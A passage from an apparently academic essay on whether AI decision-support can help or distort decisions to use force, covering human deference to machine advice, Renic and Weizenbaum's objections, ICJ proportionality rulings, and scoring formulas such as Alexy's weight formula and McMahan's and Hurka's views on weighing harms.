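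People also need time to disagree. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early-warning systems could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it gave leaders longer to decide. But a government that learns of a threat ten minutes earlier gains no extra time to decide if it also responds ten minutes earlier. Roscini would keep limits on speed even when the software only advises. He recalls the Soviet submarine officer who refused to authorise a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, while American depth charges were exploding nearby. The officer was not convinced that war had begun, and he had the authority to refuse.

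Finally, if a machine can act, people must be able to stop it. Roscini writes that they might need to if they discover an error, if a peaceful alternative becomes feasible, or if the Security Council takes measures that protect the victim. A state can call off a weeks-long campaign partway through, but it may be unable to recall a missile, so for some weapons the last chance to stop comes before launch.

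### When advice settles the decision

A government could meet all these conditions and still end up doing whatever the software recommends. Roscini warns that the volume of data, the lack of time to verify it and people's deference to machines can turn the person in charge into "a rubber stamp". An official also has personal reasons to agree with it. If she overrules a warning and the attack comes, everyone will know that she ignored it, but if she follows a false warning, she can blame the system.

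Software can also shape the choice before the official sees it. Deeks and colleagues describe a cascade in which a small bias in one algorithm's output distorts the next algorithm's input. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 60 per cent and each of three systems in a chain exaggerates the figure it receives by a tenth. The minister will see a figure of about 80 per cent, and examining only the last system will not reveal why. Deeks and colleagues accept that human decisions become less meaningful as algorithms become more advanced.

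Ministers already depend on briefings that they cannot fully check, and few people conclude that their analysts are in charge. Experiments could help show whether machine advice is different. Researchers could give officials a realistic crisis scenario, record their judgement, and then show them advice that is sometimes wrong in ways the evidence reveals. They would count how often officials correct a mistake after good advice and how often they abandon a sound judgement after bad advice. Counting only how often officials overrule the machine would not be enough, because an official who rejects good and bad advice equally often adds nothing to the decision.

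The researchers should also compare these officials with others working alone and with the machine alone. If officials with advice made better decisions than either, and caught most of the planted errors, that would support the middle view. If they followed the advice even when it was plainly wrong, the human decision would be largely a formality. The result may depend on how much time the officials have to decide. In Erskine's report, Renic proposes speeding up and slowing down simulated decisions in virtual reality to find the point at which people can no longer exercise meaningful control.

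## The case against treating the decision as a calculation

Officials who caught every planted error in an experiment might still be asking the machine the wrong question. Renic thinks this is the more serious danger of using AI in decisions about war, and it would remain even if every number were accurate. He sets aside most disputes within just war theory and asks what qualities people need to decide responsibly about force. The main one, in his view, is a *tragic sensibility*, an awareness that foresight is limited, that uncertainty is permanent and that unconstrained ambition is dangerous. He argues that relying on AI will probably weaken it.

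### What counts as success

Renic tests his argument on reasonable prospect of success and the presumption against escalation, the two principles that look easiest to compute. The second belongs to *jus ad vim*, a newer set of principles for force short of war, such as a missile strike, a special forces raid or a temporary no-fly zone. Daniel Brunstetter, who has written a book on limited force, argues that this presumption should be the guiding principle of *jus ad vim*, so that a small strike is hard to justify if it is likely to grow into open war. If calculation does harm even with these two, it is unlikely to do better with just cause or right intention.

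Some of Renic's doubts are about accuracy. Biased data produce biased forecasts, language models sometimes invent facts, and errors in an opaque system may be harder to find than a person's. Morale, will and luck also help decide wars, but they are missing from tables such as the Global Firepower ranking, which compares 145 armed forces by size, equipment, finances, geography and natural resources. Better systems might overcome some of these problems.

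His next point applies however good the system is. Estimating the chance of success requires a definition of success, and Renic argues that no definition fits every war. For Ukraine it might mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. In other wars it has meant restoring deterrence, capturing a city or turning an enemy into an ally. A model trained on past wars would need each one labelled as a success or a failure, and the same label would cover very different outcomes.

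Ukraine's three possible aims are a good reason to distrust any single figure for "the chance of success", but analysts could give each aim its own probability. The government would then have to choose which aim was worth fighting for. Even accurate probabilities would not always settle whether to fight, because most just war theorists accept that it can be right to defend important values against great odds.

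### Libya in 2011

In 2011 a NATO-led coalition intervened against Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Renic writes that the military outcome was never in doubt, and that a sufficiently advanced decision-support system would surely have predicted a quick and complete victory. The coalition did win, but Libya then collapsed politically, and slave markets eventually appeared on its coast. A forecast of military victory would have been correct but would not have covered what came afterward. Renic suggests that NATO governments should have considered not only the fighting but also the conditions that would make such a collapse less likely.

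The example is hypothetical, since no such system advised NATO, and it shows that leaders can neglect the aftermath of a war without relying on a machine. An advocate of calculation could reply that the coalition needed more forecasting, such as an estimate of how likely Libya was to have a working government five years later. Grimal and Pollard's test would require a machine to consider the aftermath. A fair verdict would also have to compare what happened in Libya after the war with what Gaddafi's forces would have done without the intervention.

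A narrower version of Renic's point still holds. A system can answer the question about Libya's future government only if somebody thinks to ask it, and officials who have just read that victory is nearly certain may see no need to. Renic wants governments to judge success by whether a war leads to a just peace. Michael Walzer thinks the legitimate aims of a war must include restoring a peaceful status quo. The philosopher Brian Orend adds that the winners must treat innocent people decently and respect the defeated side's rights and traditions. For Renic, what a just peace is and how much should be sacrificed for it are "moral and political questions, not technical ones".

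Renic expects AI to make this problem more common, but he does not claim that computers created it. The political theorist Cian O'Driscoll had already complained that just war theorists tend to take the idea of success for granted when they apply this principle. American leaders made a similar mistake in the Vietnam War when they relied on enemy body counts.

### How doubt restrains leaders

A leader with a tragic sensibility expects war to surprise her, so she wants a stronger reason for starting one. She also accepts that force cannot remedy every injustice, and that a state sometimes has to endure a wrong because fighting it would be worse. Renic fears that precise-looking forecasts will make wars seem like engineering problems and remove this reluctance. In his brief for Erskine's report, he predicts that this will lead to more imprudent and immoral uses of force.

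Renic also worries about *action bias*, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. Goalkeepers facing a penalty show it when they dive instead of standing still. He thinks that constantly working through a digital interface could strengthen this bias by making action a habit. His closest example is target selection in Gaza, where Israeli personnel reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system had marked. He concedes that the parallel is imperfect, because governments usually have longer to decide whether to start a war and more people take part.

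Renic proposes keeping some deliberate inefficiency in the process. Companies that had cut their supply chains to "just enough, just in time" had nothing in reserve when COVID-19 arrived, and he thinks a streamlined process for deciding on war would fail in the same way when conditions changed. He argues that governments should protect the time and space people need to weigh political, legal and moral considerations. This would not require banning software, and he regards further use of AI in these decisions as virtually guaranteed. He would study which interfaces let people reason and overrule the system.

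But leaders without AI have not shown much of this sensibility, and Renic himself calls the human record dismal. The officials in Friedman's survey were badly overconfident even without AI. A well-made forecast with a wide range of outcomes might make leaders humbler than their own intuition does. Renic could answer that a poor record is a reason to keep trying to cultivate wisdom, but he would then need to show that governments can do so.

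Doubt does not always restrain a government either. If it cannot be sure its neighbour is peaceful, it may attack first out of fear. A leader can also use the idea of tragedy to excuse a reckless war, by describing it as a sad necessity for which nobody is to blame.

### When the criteria take the blame

Renic warns that just war theory can itself turn into "a box-ticking technical exercise". He borrows Erskine's 2024 description of a system that lets people "shrug off responsibility for consequential decisions by submitting to strict criteria and calculations". This can happen even with a list on paper. A minister who has ticked off just cause, last resort and proportionality may come to feel that the criteria determined the decision and she only carried it out.

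In the same article, Erskine identifies two risks of using software to help apply the criteria. She calls the first "misplaced responsibility", the illusion that the tool can replace people as responsible agents. The second is "predicted permissibility", where the software gives a single, overconfident answer to a question that has several defensible ones. She argues that either could make a particular war seem more permissible and gradually weaken the international norms that restrain states.

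Suppose five government lawyers would split three to two on whether an attack is imminent. If a system trained on their past opinions reports only that the attack is imminent, the minister will not learn that two of them would have disagreed. She might have delayed the strike if she had heard them argue.

A checklist can also prevent a war. A leader who must satisfy every condition can fail on any of them, and critics can point to any she has not met. Without a list, she could rely on a general feeling that her cause is right. The danger is treating the list as a substitute for argument. A government could reduce that danger by requiring written reasons, including any dissent, for each condition marked as met.

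Erskine does not propose abandoning these systems either. She wants leaders to learn that the outputs are guesses based on data, and designers to include warnings and avoid making the software seem human. She also wants states to agree on further duties about whether, when and how to use such systems when considering war. Reminders of responsibility are simple to add, but people easily learn to ignore a warning that appears every time they open a program.

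### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a more sweeping objection in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, arguing that people should keep some tasks from computers even if computers can perform them. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's own statements into questions. He was startled by how quickly users became emotionally involved with it.

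The Social Science Research Council's short summary of Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* sets out his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computational activity that people can ultimately program. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take account of non-mathematical things such as emotions. Hannah Arendt's writing on the American officials behind the Vietnam War was part of the background. Berry (2023) notes in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum quoted her remark that such policymakers "did not judge; they calculated".

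Weizenbaum's distinction challenges one of the main arguments for machines, that they are free from emotion. A leader who feels nothing at the prospect of 10,000 deaths may fail to understand what she is choosing. Compassion can be part of judging well, although the distinction does not explain how to keep compassion while excluding the desire for revenge.

One of Weizenbaum's stories shows how a moral question can become a technical one. The University of St Andrews' lecture notes on his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* describe a group of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They thought moral opposition was not enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. By competing to offer a better method, they had stopped asking whether the United States should be doing this at all. They may have believed that mines would do less harm and that a moral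 protest would change nothing. Advisers whose government has no right to strike face the same temptation to calculate the least harmful strike instead of opposing any strike.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

Harper (2024), in *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?*, writes that machines may be unable to reproduce every part of human decision-making, and that people may not want them to. Better technology can show that machines are able to do this, but it cannot by itself show that they should.

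Weizenbaum made claims of both kinds on the same page. He accepted that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions in law or psychiatry, but wrote that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept", an objection that greater accuracy would not resolve. Berry (2024) develops the idea in *Judging Computation*, suggesting that a question can be ethically "uncomputable" if a society considers it unsuitable for computation, even when a computer could answer it.

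Weizenbaum also wrote that because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This claim is weaker because "now" ties it to the state of the technology. A language model can write a competent essay on what a just peace requires, so anyone who relies on this claim has to explain what wisdom involves beyond the ability to write one.

Some of Renic's claims depend on the system making errors, and others don't. If a system had correctly forecast the result of every war for fifty years, his complaints about biased data and invented facts would no longer matter. But somebody would still have to choose which result to ask about, and his fear that leaders would stop thinking about the peace might become more serious, because few officials would dare to question such a system.

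But that fear is a prediction about how people behave, which could be wrong. Renic supports it with historical cases in which people narrowed the question without AI. Researchers could test it more directly by giving two groups of officials the same hypothetical crisis, telling only one group the odds of victory, and then counting how often each group asked about the aftermath or about alternatives to war. If the officials who saw the odds asked just as often, Renic's argument would lose much of its support.

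That experiment would not refute Weizenbaum's stronger claim, but he would still need a reason to refuse a machine's decision even if it led to fewer deaths. One possible reason is that a state owes the people it will kill, and the soldiers it will send to die, a decision by someone who understands what death is. People who judge decisions only by their results will not accept this and will ask how many additional deaths the principle would justify.

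### The cost of refusing to calculate

In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) accepts that handing lethal decisions to machines may be an abdication of responsibility, but argues that a commander who refuses to use AI can also have "dirty hands", meaning that she shares in a moral wrong. If she knowingly chooses a less discriminating human process over an available, more precise AI option, she accepts avoidable harm in order to feel morally safe.

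Filler writes about force within a war, where it is easier to show that one method is more precise than another. The argument applies to the decision to start a war only if machines improve that decision. If they do, a government that refuses their help on principle has to justify the deaths that better advice would have prevented.

A decision to use force still depends on the odds when nobody states them. In the earlier example of a strike that kills 500 people, a minister who approves it to reduce the expected number of deaths is acting as if the chance of a wider war is below 3 per cent, even if she never gives a figure. Renic could fairly reply that writing down "2 per cent" gives a guess more authority than it deserves.

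A government could take both concerns seriously by having ministers write down, before they see any forecast, what kind of peace they want, what they would count as failure and what they would be willing to do after the fighting ends. For Libya, they would have had to say who would govern the country and who would disarm the militias. Analysts would then estimate the chances of achieving those aims as well as of winning the war. This would take days or weeks, so it could help with an intervention like the one in Libya but not with a missile warning that leaves ten minutes to respond.

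## Whether legal proportionality can be measured

A written statement of aims matters in law as well as in ethics. On the purposive reading of ad bellum proportionality, judging whether a response is excessive requires knowing what the state is trying to achieve. The quantitative reading does not require knowing the state's aims, and a program could apply most of it from damage reports.

Take the earlier example of raiders from a camp of two hundred who kill three border guards. A quantitative rule might say that a response is proportionate if

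D(response) / D(attack) ≤ k

where D is the damage done and k is the highest ratio the law tolerates. An air strike that kills everyone in the camp has a ratio of 200 to 3, or about 67. Analysts can check both figures after the strike, but the purposive reading turns on how the raiders would have reacted to smaller attacks that never took place.

The quantitative rule also has gaps. The law sets no value for k, and D has to measure deaths, ships and buildings on one scale. If the attack is imminent but has not begun, D(attack) is also a forecast, and Roscini would require a reasonable expectation of the attack's form and effects, beyond mere speculation. For a series of small attacks, the result depends on how many are counted. Roberto Ago, the UN rapporteur, accepted that a state facing repeated attacks may end them with a single, much larger action. If the raiders had killed three guards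 a month for a year, counting all the deaths would reduce the ratio for the same air strike from 67 to less than 6.

Most scholars reject the quantitative reading because it could deprive a state of its only effective defence. If k were 10 and nothing less than destroying the camp would stop the raids, the state would have to put up with them. Roscini still treats quantities as evidence, since a response far larger than the attack may be punishment rather than defence.

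### What the International Court of Justice compared

The Court has applied proportionality without adopting a formula. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the United States said it was defending El Salvador against rebels whom Nicaragua supplied. The Court found, at paragraph 237, that the mining of Nicaraguan ports and the US attacks on ports, oil installations and a naval base were out of proportion to Nicaragua's aid, even though the exact scale of that aid was uncertain. It also objected that the US activities had continued long after any supposed armed attack by Nicaragua.

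The same paragraph deals separately with necessity. University of Cambridge slides on self-defence quote the Court's finding that El Salvador had completely repulsed the rebels' main offensive several months before the US measures began. The slides also present the law as a sum in which an armed attack plus necessity plus proportionality equals lawful self-defence. The plus signs mean "and", so a very strong case on necessity cannot make up for a disproportionate response.

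*Oil Platforms* (2003) comes closest to the quantitative reading. In 1988 a mine badly damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf, without sinking it or killing anyone. The US navy responded with Operation Praying Mantis, which destroyed oil platforms, two Iranian frigates, and other vessels and aircraft. At paragraph 77 the Court found this destruction disproportionate to the damage done to one ship by a mine whose origin nobody had established. It refused to judge the attacks on the platforms separately from the rest of the operation. A programmer would therefore have to decide where an operation begins and ends before adding up its effects.

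In *Armed Activities* (2005), the Court's main comparison concerned distance. Uganda had sent troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo, claiming self-defence against cross-border rebel raids. The Court observed at paragraph 147 that seizing airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres from the border was neither proportionate to those raids nor necessary to stop them. Roscini adds that the rebels did not operate from those places.

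The Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons fits the purposive reading better. In paragraphs 96 and 97, the Court could not conclude definitively that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival is at stake. It based this on how much the state stood to lose, and did not weigh the deaths from a nuclear strike against the deaths from the attack. Roscini infers that a system would have to be able to determine whether a state's survival was at stake before it recommended nuclear weapons.

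The Court did not set a maximum ratio of damage, a time limit or a permitted distance in any of these rulings. It also did not say whether Praying Mantis would have been proportionate if the mine had killed ten sailors, or a hundred. The rulings would therefore provide very little data for a statistical model. In all three disputes between states, the Court had already found that the state claiming self-defence had not shown an armed attack by its opponent, so its remarks on proportionality were additional reasons. It also thought the responses in all three were clearly excessive, so those remarks give little guidance on close cases.

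### Duration, distance, targets, weapons and harm

Lawyers usually judge proportionality by how long the response lasts, how far it extends, what it hits, which weapons the state uses and how much harm it does. Duration and distance are easy to measure, but the limits on them depend on the attack. A response may normally continue only until the attack is over, though the lawyer Yoram Dinstein thinks a state fighting a full-scale war of self-defence may continue until the enemy's total defeat. A response should also normally stay in the area the attack comes from. That rule suits a local attack, such as Argentina's on the Falklands, but against an invasion on the scale of Russia's in Ukraine, strikes far from the border may be proportionate, even at a distance that could be disproportionate in response to a smaller attack.

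Assessing targets is mainly a matter of classification. Green and Waters (2015), in *Military Targeting in the Context of Self-Defence Actions*, argue that the law of self-defence itself restricts which targets a state may choose, in addition to the rules on conduct during war. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States failed to prove that the platforms were military. Image-recognition software might help to identify radar equipment on a platform, and people could check the result. But Roscini describes a possible exception in self-defence law that would allow a state to attack civilian objects, such as businesses that finance the enemy's war effort, if doing so is essential to stopping the enemy's attack. The rules on conduct during war would still forbid attacking them. A photograph cannot show whether attacking a target is essential, because that depends on the defensive purpose.

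The legal test of proportionality is whether a less destructive weapon would have achieved the same defensive aim. A weapon's explosive power is easy to state in numbers but isn't enough to decide this, because a large bomb may be proportionate against a deeply buried missile site and disproportionate against a truck.

Lawyers disagree about whether civilian deaths, the most obvious harm to count, belong in the proportionality calculation. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* treats harm to civilians as a matter for the in bello rule, with "no direct bearing" on proportionality in self-defence. Just Security's *Proportionality in Self-Defense*, part of a dispute about Israel's campaign in Gaza, rejects the claim that total civilian harm can never make a campaign disproportionate. Roscini also counts civilian harm. Two programs could therefore produce the same accurate death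 count but reach different verdicts because only one included it in the calculation.

These assessments also have to continue throughout the fighting. Roscini points out that a response can start out proportionate and become disproportionate as the threat recedes. A program that approved a campaign on its first day would have to repeat the assessment with new information.

### Kretzmer on necessity

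Kretzmer (2013), in *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum*, calls the two readings the "tit for tat" and "means-end" tests. He generally prefers the second, which depends mainly on whether the means are necessary for a legitimate end. He therefore concludes that ad bellum proportionality "is not really proportionality at all", a conclusion Roscini quotes.

Kretzmer thinks most disputes about proportionality are really about which ends force may serve. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force only to halt and repel an attack, or also to protect itself against future attacks by the same enemy, or even to deter them. Suppose raiders attack a state and then return to their camp. Halting the raid now requires no force. Preventing the next one might require destroying their trucks, and deterring them from trying again might require destroying the camp.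 A program could correctly estimate the force needed for each end, but those estimates would not determine which end the law allows.

However, Kretzmer does not rely on necessity alone. He thinks the tit for tat test may suit some cases, such as a response to a limited attack. He also accepts a test of "narrow proportionality", which force fails if its harm outweighs its benefits to the state using it. He suggests that lawyers have neglected this test because they assume it belongs only to the rules on conduct during war. Suppose the raiders can be stopped from stealing cattle only by an attack that would kill hundreds of people. The attack passes the means-end test, and only the narrow test gives a reason to forbid it. Applying the narrow test means weighing different kinds of things against each other, a process that scoring systems try to make orderly.

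### Scoring a cyber operation

*Measured Responses to Cyber Attacks Using Schmitt Analysis* (Michael, Wingfield and Wijesekera, 2003) was an early attempt to score a related legal judgement, whether a cyber operation counts as a use of force. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt had proposed judging cyber attacks by their consequences, using criteria that the Infosec Institute describes as a seven-factor scheme. The paper applied a numerical version to attack scenarios for a system that depends heavily on software. The scores help to judge whether an operation is a use of force, but they do not establish that it is an armed attack or what response would be proportionate.

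An invented example shows how much the result depends on the way the scores are combined. Operation A secretly alters hospital records, and over several months many patients die from wrong doses. Operation B wipes the computers in a defence ministry's payroll office, and staff restore them from backups the next day. The table scores each factor from 0 to 10, with higher scores indicating more strongly that the operation is a use of force.

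| Factor | A: hospital records | B: payroll computers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | 10 | 2 |
| Immediacy of the effects | 2 | 9 |
| Directness of the causal link | 3 | 9 |
| Invasiveness | 7 | 9 |
| Measurability of the effects | 3 | 8 |
| Lack of presumed legitimacy | 9 | 8 |
| State responsibility | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 5.4 | 7.3 |

The plain average rates wiping the payroll computers (B) as more like a use of force than killing patients (A). If severity counts three times, the order reverses, with 6.4 for A and 6.1 for B. Most people would probably prefer the second result, but they would be using their legal judgement to correct the formula. A programmer could instead treat any operation that kills people as a use of force, whatever its other scores, but that would also be a legal judgement.

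Scoring can still help two lawyers who disagree about operation A find out whether they differ over its severity, the causal link or the evidence of a state's involvement. They could then look for evidence on that point instead of repeating their overall opinions.

### Alexy's weight formula

The best-known formula for legal balancing comes from constitutional law. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) responded to critics such as the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that no rational standards exist for weighing one right against another. According to Alexy, judges can often give good reasons for rating an interference with a right as light, moderate or serious, and then compare the interference with the importance of the competing right.

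He used two German cases. In one, the Federal Constitutional Court treated compulsory health warnings as a light interference with tobacco companies' freedom, and the health risks of smoking as a weighty reason for it. The other concerned *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that had called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court had awarded him 12,000 marks in damages. The constitutional court considered damages a serious restriction on free expression. It thought that "born Murderer", in its satirical context, did only moderate or light harm, which did not justify damages. It considered "cripple" a serious violation of the officer's rights and let the damages for that insult stand.

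The full formula compares two sides:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

In the formula, I is how intensely a decision affects an interest, A is the interest's abstract importance, and R is how reliable the factual assumptions are. Alexy scores light, moderate and serious effects as 1, 2 and 4, and uses the same numbers for abstract importance. Reliability is 1 for an assumption that is certain, ½ for one that is plausible and ¼ for one that is not evidently false. If W is above 1, the first interest prevails. If W is exactly 1, the formula does not determine which interest prevails.

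To adapt Alexy's formula to self-defence, a lawyer could put the harm from a response on the top line and the interest in defence on the bottom. If the two interests are equally important in the abstract and the harm from the response is certain, a serious attack backed by only plausible evidence scores 4 × ½ = 2, so it could not justify more than moderate harm. If the evidence is merely not evidently false, the score is 4 × ¼ = 1, and the formula would still not rule out light harm. The law is stricter because it requires the evidence to meet a threshold before a state may use any force, rather than just giving doubtful evidence less weight. On Roscini's account, an attack that is merely possible does not meet that threshold.

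Alexy also answers the objection that the things being weighed are too different to compare. He argues that judges only have to compare how much an insult and a sum of money each matter under the constitution, not the two things directly. Two hostile states share the UN Charter, but usually no court scores the harms before one of them uses force, and the government that wants to strike does the scoring itself.

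### The spacing of the scale

Suppose a state bombs a harbour to stop its enemy from laying mines in a shipping lane. Officials agree that the bombing seriously damages the harbour's trade, an interest of light importance in the abstract, and moderately protects free navigation, an interest of moderate importance. They are equally sure of the facts on both sides. They therefore score the harm as serious × light and the defence as moderate × moderate.

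| Scores for light, moderate, serious | Harm (serious × light) | Defence (moderate × moderate) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | Defence prevails |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 | 4 | Harm prevails |

The facts and the officials' ratings are the same in every row. The strike changes from proportionate to disproportionate only because someone has assigned a different number to the word "serious". That number represents how much worse serious harm is than moderate harm, and no one can derive it from a damage report.

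The spacing between scores does not affect the result in the simplest version of the formula, which compares one rating on each side, because serious outranks moderate whether it scores 3, 4 or 5. The spacing can affect the result when the formula multiplies several ratings, as it must to include importance and reliability as well as intensity.

Alexy doubles the score at each step because he thinks the protection that rights give should grow faster than the interference with them. His example uses a finer scale with nine levels and a court that imprisons someone for life for throwing a cigar stub into the street. With doubling, the weight of the prisoner's freedom is 256. With evenly spaced scores and subtraction instead of division, it is 8. His view is reasonable, but he builds it into the scale before anyone has looked at the facts of a case.

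The numbers in Alexy's formula illustrate the structure of an argument that judges still have to make in words. He does not present the formula as a measuring instrument. He denies that anyone can place these interferences on a continuous scale, and says the real premises are "not numbers but judgments".

### Reasoning about magnitudes without numbers

In *The Logic of Proportionality*, Sartor (2013) argues that weighing can be quantitative and rational even when nobody can give exact figures. People can often see which of two objects is longer without a ruler, and they choose restaurants by roughly balancing food, service and price. Citing psychological research, he suggests that humans, like other animals, can add and compare approximate magnitudes. He thinks people use this ability when they judge how much a law would reduce privacy or improve security.

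His model estimates how far an action advances or sets back each value, as a share of what could realistically be achieved. It multiplies each effect by the value's importance and adds up the results. It therefore compares a particular action's effects on security and liberty, not security and liberty as such. When the model is applied to self-defence, "national survival" should not automatically outweigh everything else. If a strike would reduce a threat to the state's survival only slightly, that slight reduction is the benefit to weigh against the deaths it causes.

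This answers the claim that judgement without numbers must be arbitrary, but it does not remove the problem of spacing. The two sides are close in the harbour example, and approximate magnitudes help least in close cases. Sartor accepts that people may remain unsure, as they might be about which of two twisted lines is longer. Someone can straighten the lines and measure them, but there is no similar check on how much a country's trade matters compared with free navigation.

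Sartor also raises the objection that the input magnitudes are private to each person's mind, so anyone could reach any outcome by changing them. He admits he cannot fully explain how people come to share these magnitudes, though he expects upbringing, experience and legal materials to play a part. Earlier decisions provide a firmer constraint, which he kept when he returned to the subject in *A Quantitative Approach to Proportionality* (2018).

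### What scoring is still good for

Some options can be compared without weighing one value against another or measuring how far apart the options are on each. Sartor's example is extending copyright from seventy to ninety years after an author's death. If the extension gives authors no further incentive to write and restricts access to knowledge, it is worse than the current term in one respect and better in none. Similarly, if two strikes would stop the raids equally well and differ only in how many people they kill, a program can reject the deadlier one without assigning a value to a life.

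A program could also check a new decision against earlier ones. Suppose a court has ruled that a measure does too much harm for the good it does. A second measure that does more harm and no more good must also fail, if those are the only values at stake. So if Praying Mantis was a disproportionate response to one damaged warship, a larger operation that responded to the same damage and had no greater defensive benefit would also be disproportionate. The method would not settle a case in which both the response and the attack were larger, and it assumes that the earlier decision was right.

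Officials could deal with the spacing problem by trying several scales. If the harm is serious and affects a moderately important interest, while the defence gives moderate protection to a light interest, the scores are 6 to 2, 8 to 2 or 10 to 2 on the three scales in the table. The harm prevails on all three, so the spacing does not affect the verdict. In the harbour example the verdict changes with the scale, and the minister should learn that the ratings do not settle the matter, rather than see only the result from the scale the programmer chose.

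Alexy also uses his formula backwards, to work out what a court must have assumed. Germany's constitutional court upheld a ban on cannabis although it considered the factual case for the ban only plausible. If both sides have equal abstract importance, even the most serious danger to public health scores only 4 × ½ = 2, so the court cannot have rated the interference with liberty as more than moderate. A parliamentary committee could apply the same reasoning to a government that calls a strike proportionate on the basis of plausible intelligence. If the strike killed hundreds of people, ministers would have to explain why they rated that harm as only moderate, or why the interest they were defending was important enough to outweigh it.

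## Whether moral costs and benefits of war share a scale

Ministers who rate a strike's harm as "moderate" will soon face questions that no court has settled, such as whether a conscript's death weighs as much as a civilian's. These questions did not arise in the earlier sum of expected deaths, which counted every death equally and ignored everything else. Most philosophers who write about proportionality in war reject such a sum, including some who want leaders to estimate consequences carefully. They exclude some effects and give others more or less weight, but they disagree about which effects to exclude and how to weigh the rest.

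### Which benefits and harms count

Not all of a war's good effects count in its favour. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2014) points out in *Proportionality And Just Cause* that an unjust aggressor benefits from achieving its aims, but that this benefit cannot offset the harm to its victims.

Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), excludes much more. He counts a benefit only if it belongs to one of the war's just causes, including the conditional ones that cannot justify starting a war by themselves. The Second World War ended the Depression, but he thinks no government can justify killing people by pointing to an economic recovery. He also excludes faster progress in nuclear power and the pleasure of soldiers who were tired of training. He puts no such limit on the kinds of harm that count. The table applies his view to five effects, most of them from his own examples.

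| Effect of a war | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Military spending lifts the world out of a recession | No, because economic recovery is not a just cause |
| The war pushes the world into a recession | Yes, against the war |
| Victory restores oil production that the aggressor had seized and stopped | Yes, in its favour, because the loss came from the aggression |
| Building a coalition for the 1991 Gulf War helps Israeli–Palestinian peace talks | No, because this is a by-product of the means of fighting |
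| Defeating Iraq ends its payments to suicide bombers' families, and terrorism falls | Yes, in its favour, because ending support for terrorism is a legitimate aim |

To apply Hurka's test, a program would therefore have to forecast both the size of an economic gain and how the war would produce it.

In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan gives a different reason why some economic benefits count. Suppose a state defending itself buys weapons from a neutral country, whose economy grows as a result. The state's victory also removes a regime that had severely restricted a neighbour's trade. McMahan agrees that only the neighbour's gain can help to justify harming the aggressors, but he says this is because the aggressors were responsible for the neighbour's poverty and not for the arms makers' lack of sales.

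The two explanations lead to different results when the war harms the arms makers. If the defending state's bombs destroy the arms makers' empty warehouse, McMahan would let their extra profits offset that loss. He doubts that these profits could offset anyone else's economic losses, and thinks they are even less likely to offset a death. A program based on his view would have to record who received each benefit and who suffered each harm, since a total for each side would leave that out.

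### Narrow and wide proportionality

McMahan also separates two tests that writers on war often treat as one. *Narrow proportionality* concerns harm to people who are *liable* to it, meaning that they have forfeited, by their own actions, their right not to suffer it. Liability has limits, so killing a pickpocket to save a wallet would be disproportionate in the narrow sense, even though he is liable to a shove.

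*Wide proportionality* concerns harm to people who are not liable to it, such as civilians living near a target. They keep their rights, so a state can justify harming them only if doing so is necessary to prevent substantially greater harm to other people who are not liable.

Most just war theorists have applied only the wide test to war, because they assumed that enemy soldiers are always liable to be killed. McMahan rejects that assumption. Many soldiers in an unjust war are young, have heard only their own government's account of it, and face punishment if they refuse to fight. Some contribute very little to it. These facts reduce how much harm they are liable to, and he thinks some are not liable to be killed.

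Hurka keeps the traditional distinction between soldiers and civilians and arrives at different weights. He thinks a state at war may kill almost any number of enemy soldiers to save one of its own people. In his view, it may give its own civilians somewhat more weight than enemy civilians, but it should treat its own soldiers and enemy civilians as roughly equal. He gives no exact ratio, and dismisses the idea that we could use a formula to work out that "2.7 enemy lives equal one of ours".

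A judgment of proportionality must also give some weight to deaths among the defending state's own people. In *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, McMahan argues that the death of someone who freely accepted the risks of a defensive war cannot make the war disproportionate. But some citizens would rather surrender, and children cannot consent. He therefore suggests discounting the harm to a state's own people according to how much popular support the war has.

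Before a forecast of 1,000 deaths can go into a moral calculation, someone has to find out how many of the dead would be conscripts, how many would have chosen to fight and how many would be children, and decide what difference each fact makes.

### How many deaths may the defence of self-government cause?

The *bloodless invasion* is a thought experiment about a state that wants another country's territory or political obedience and will kill only if its victims resist. Since nobody dies if they surrender, the case tests whether there is a limit to the deaths that a defensive war for self-government can justify.

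The philosophers Richard Norman and David Rodin used cases like this to challenge the right of national defence. Lazar, in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, sets out the argument in detail. In shortened form, it runs as follows:

1. Killing in war needs the same justification as killing in ordinary life.
2. In ordinary life, people may kill only to protect vital interests, such as staying alive or not being tortured, unless those they kill are culpable for the threat.
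3. Some invaders threaten only a people's political control of its territory, which is not a vital interest of any individual.
4. No army can repel such an invasion without killing many people who are not culpable.

It follows that the victims may not fight. Lazar finds this conclusion unacceptable and rejects the first premise. He thinks a theory of war needs principles that apply only to war.

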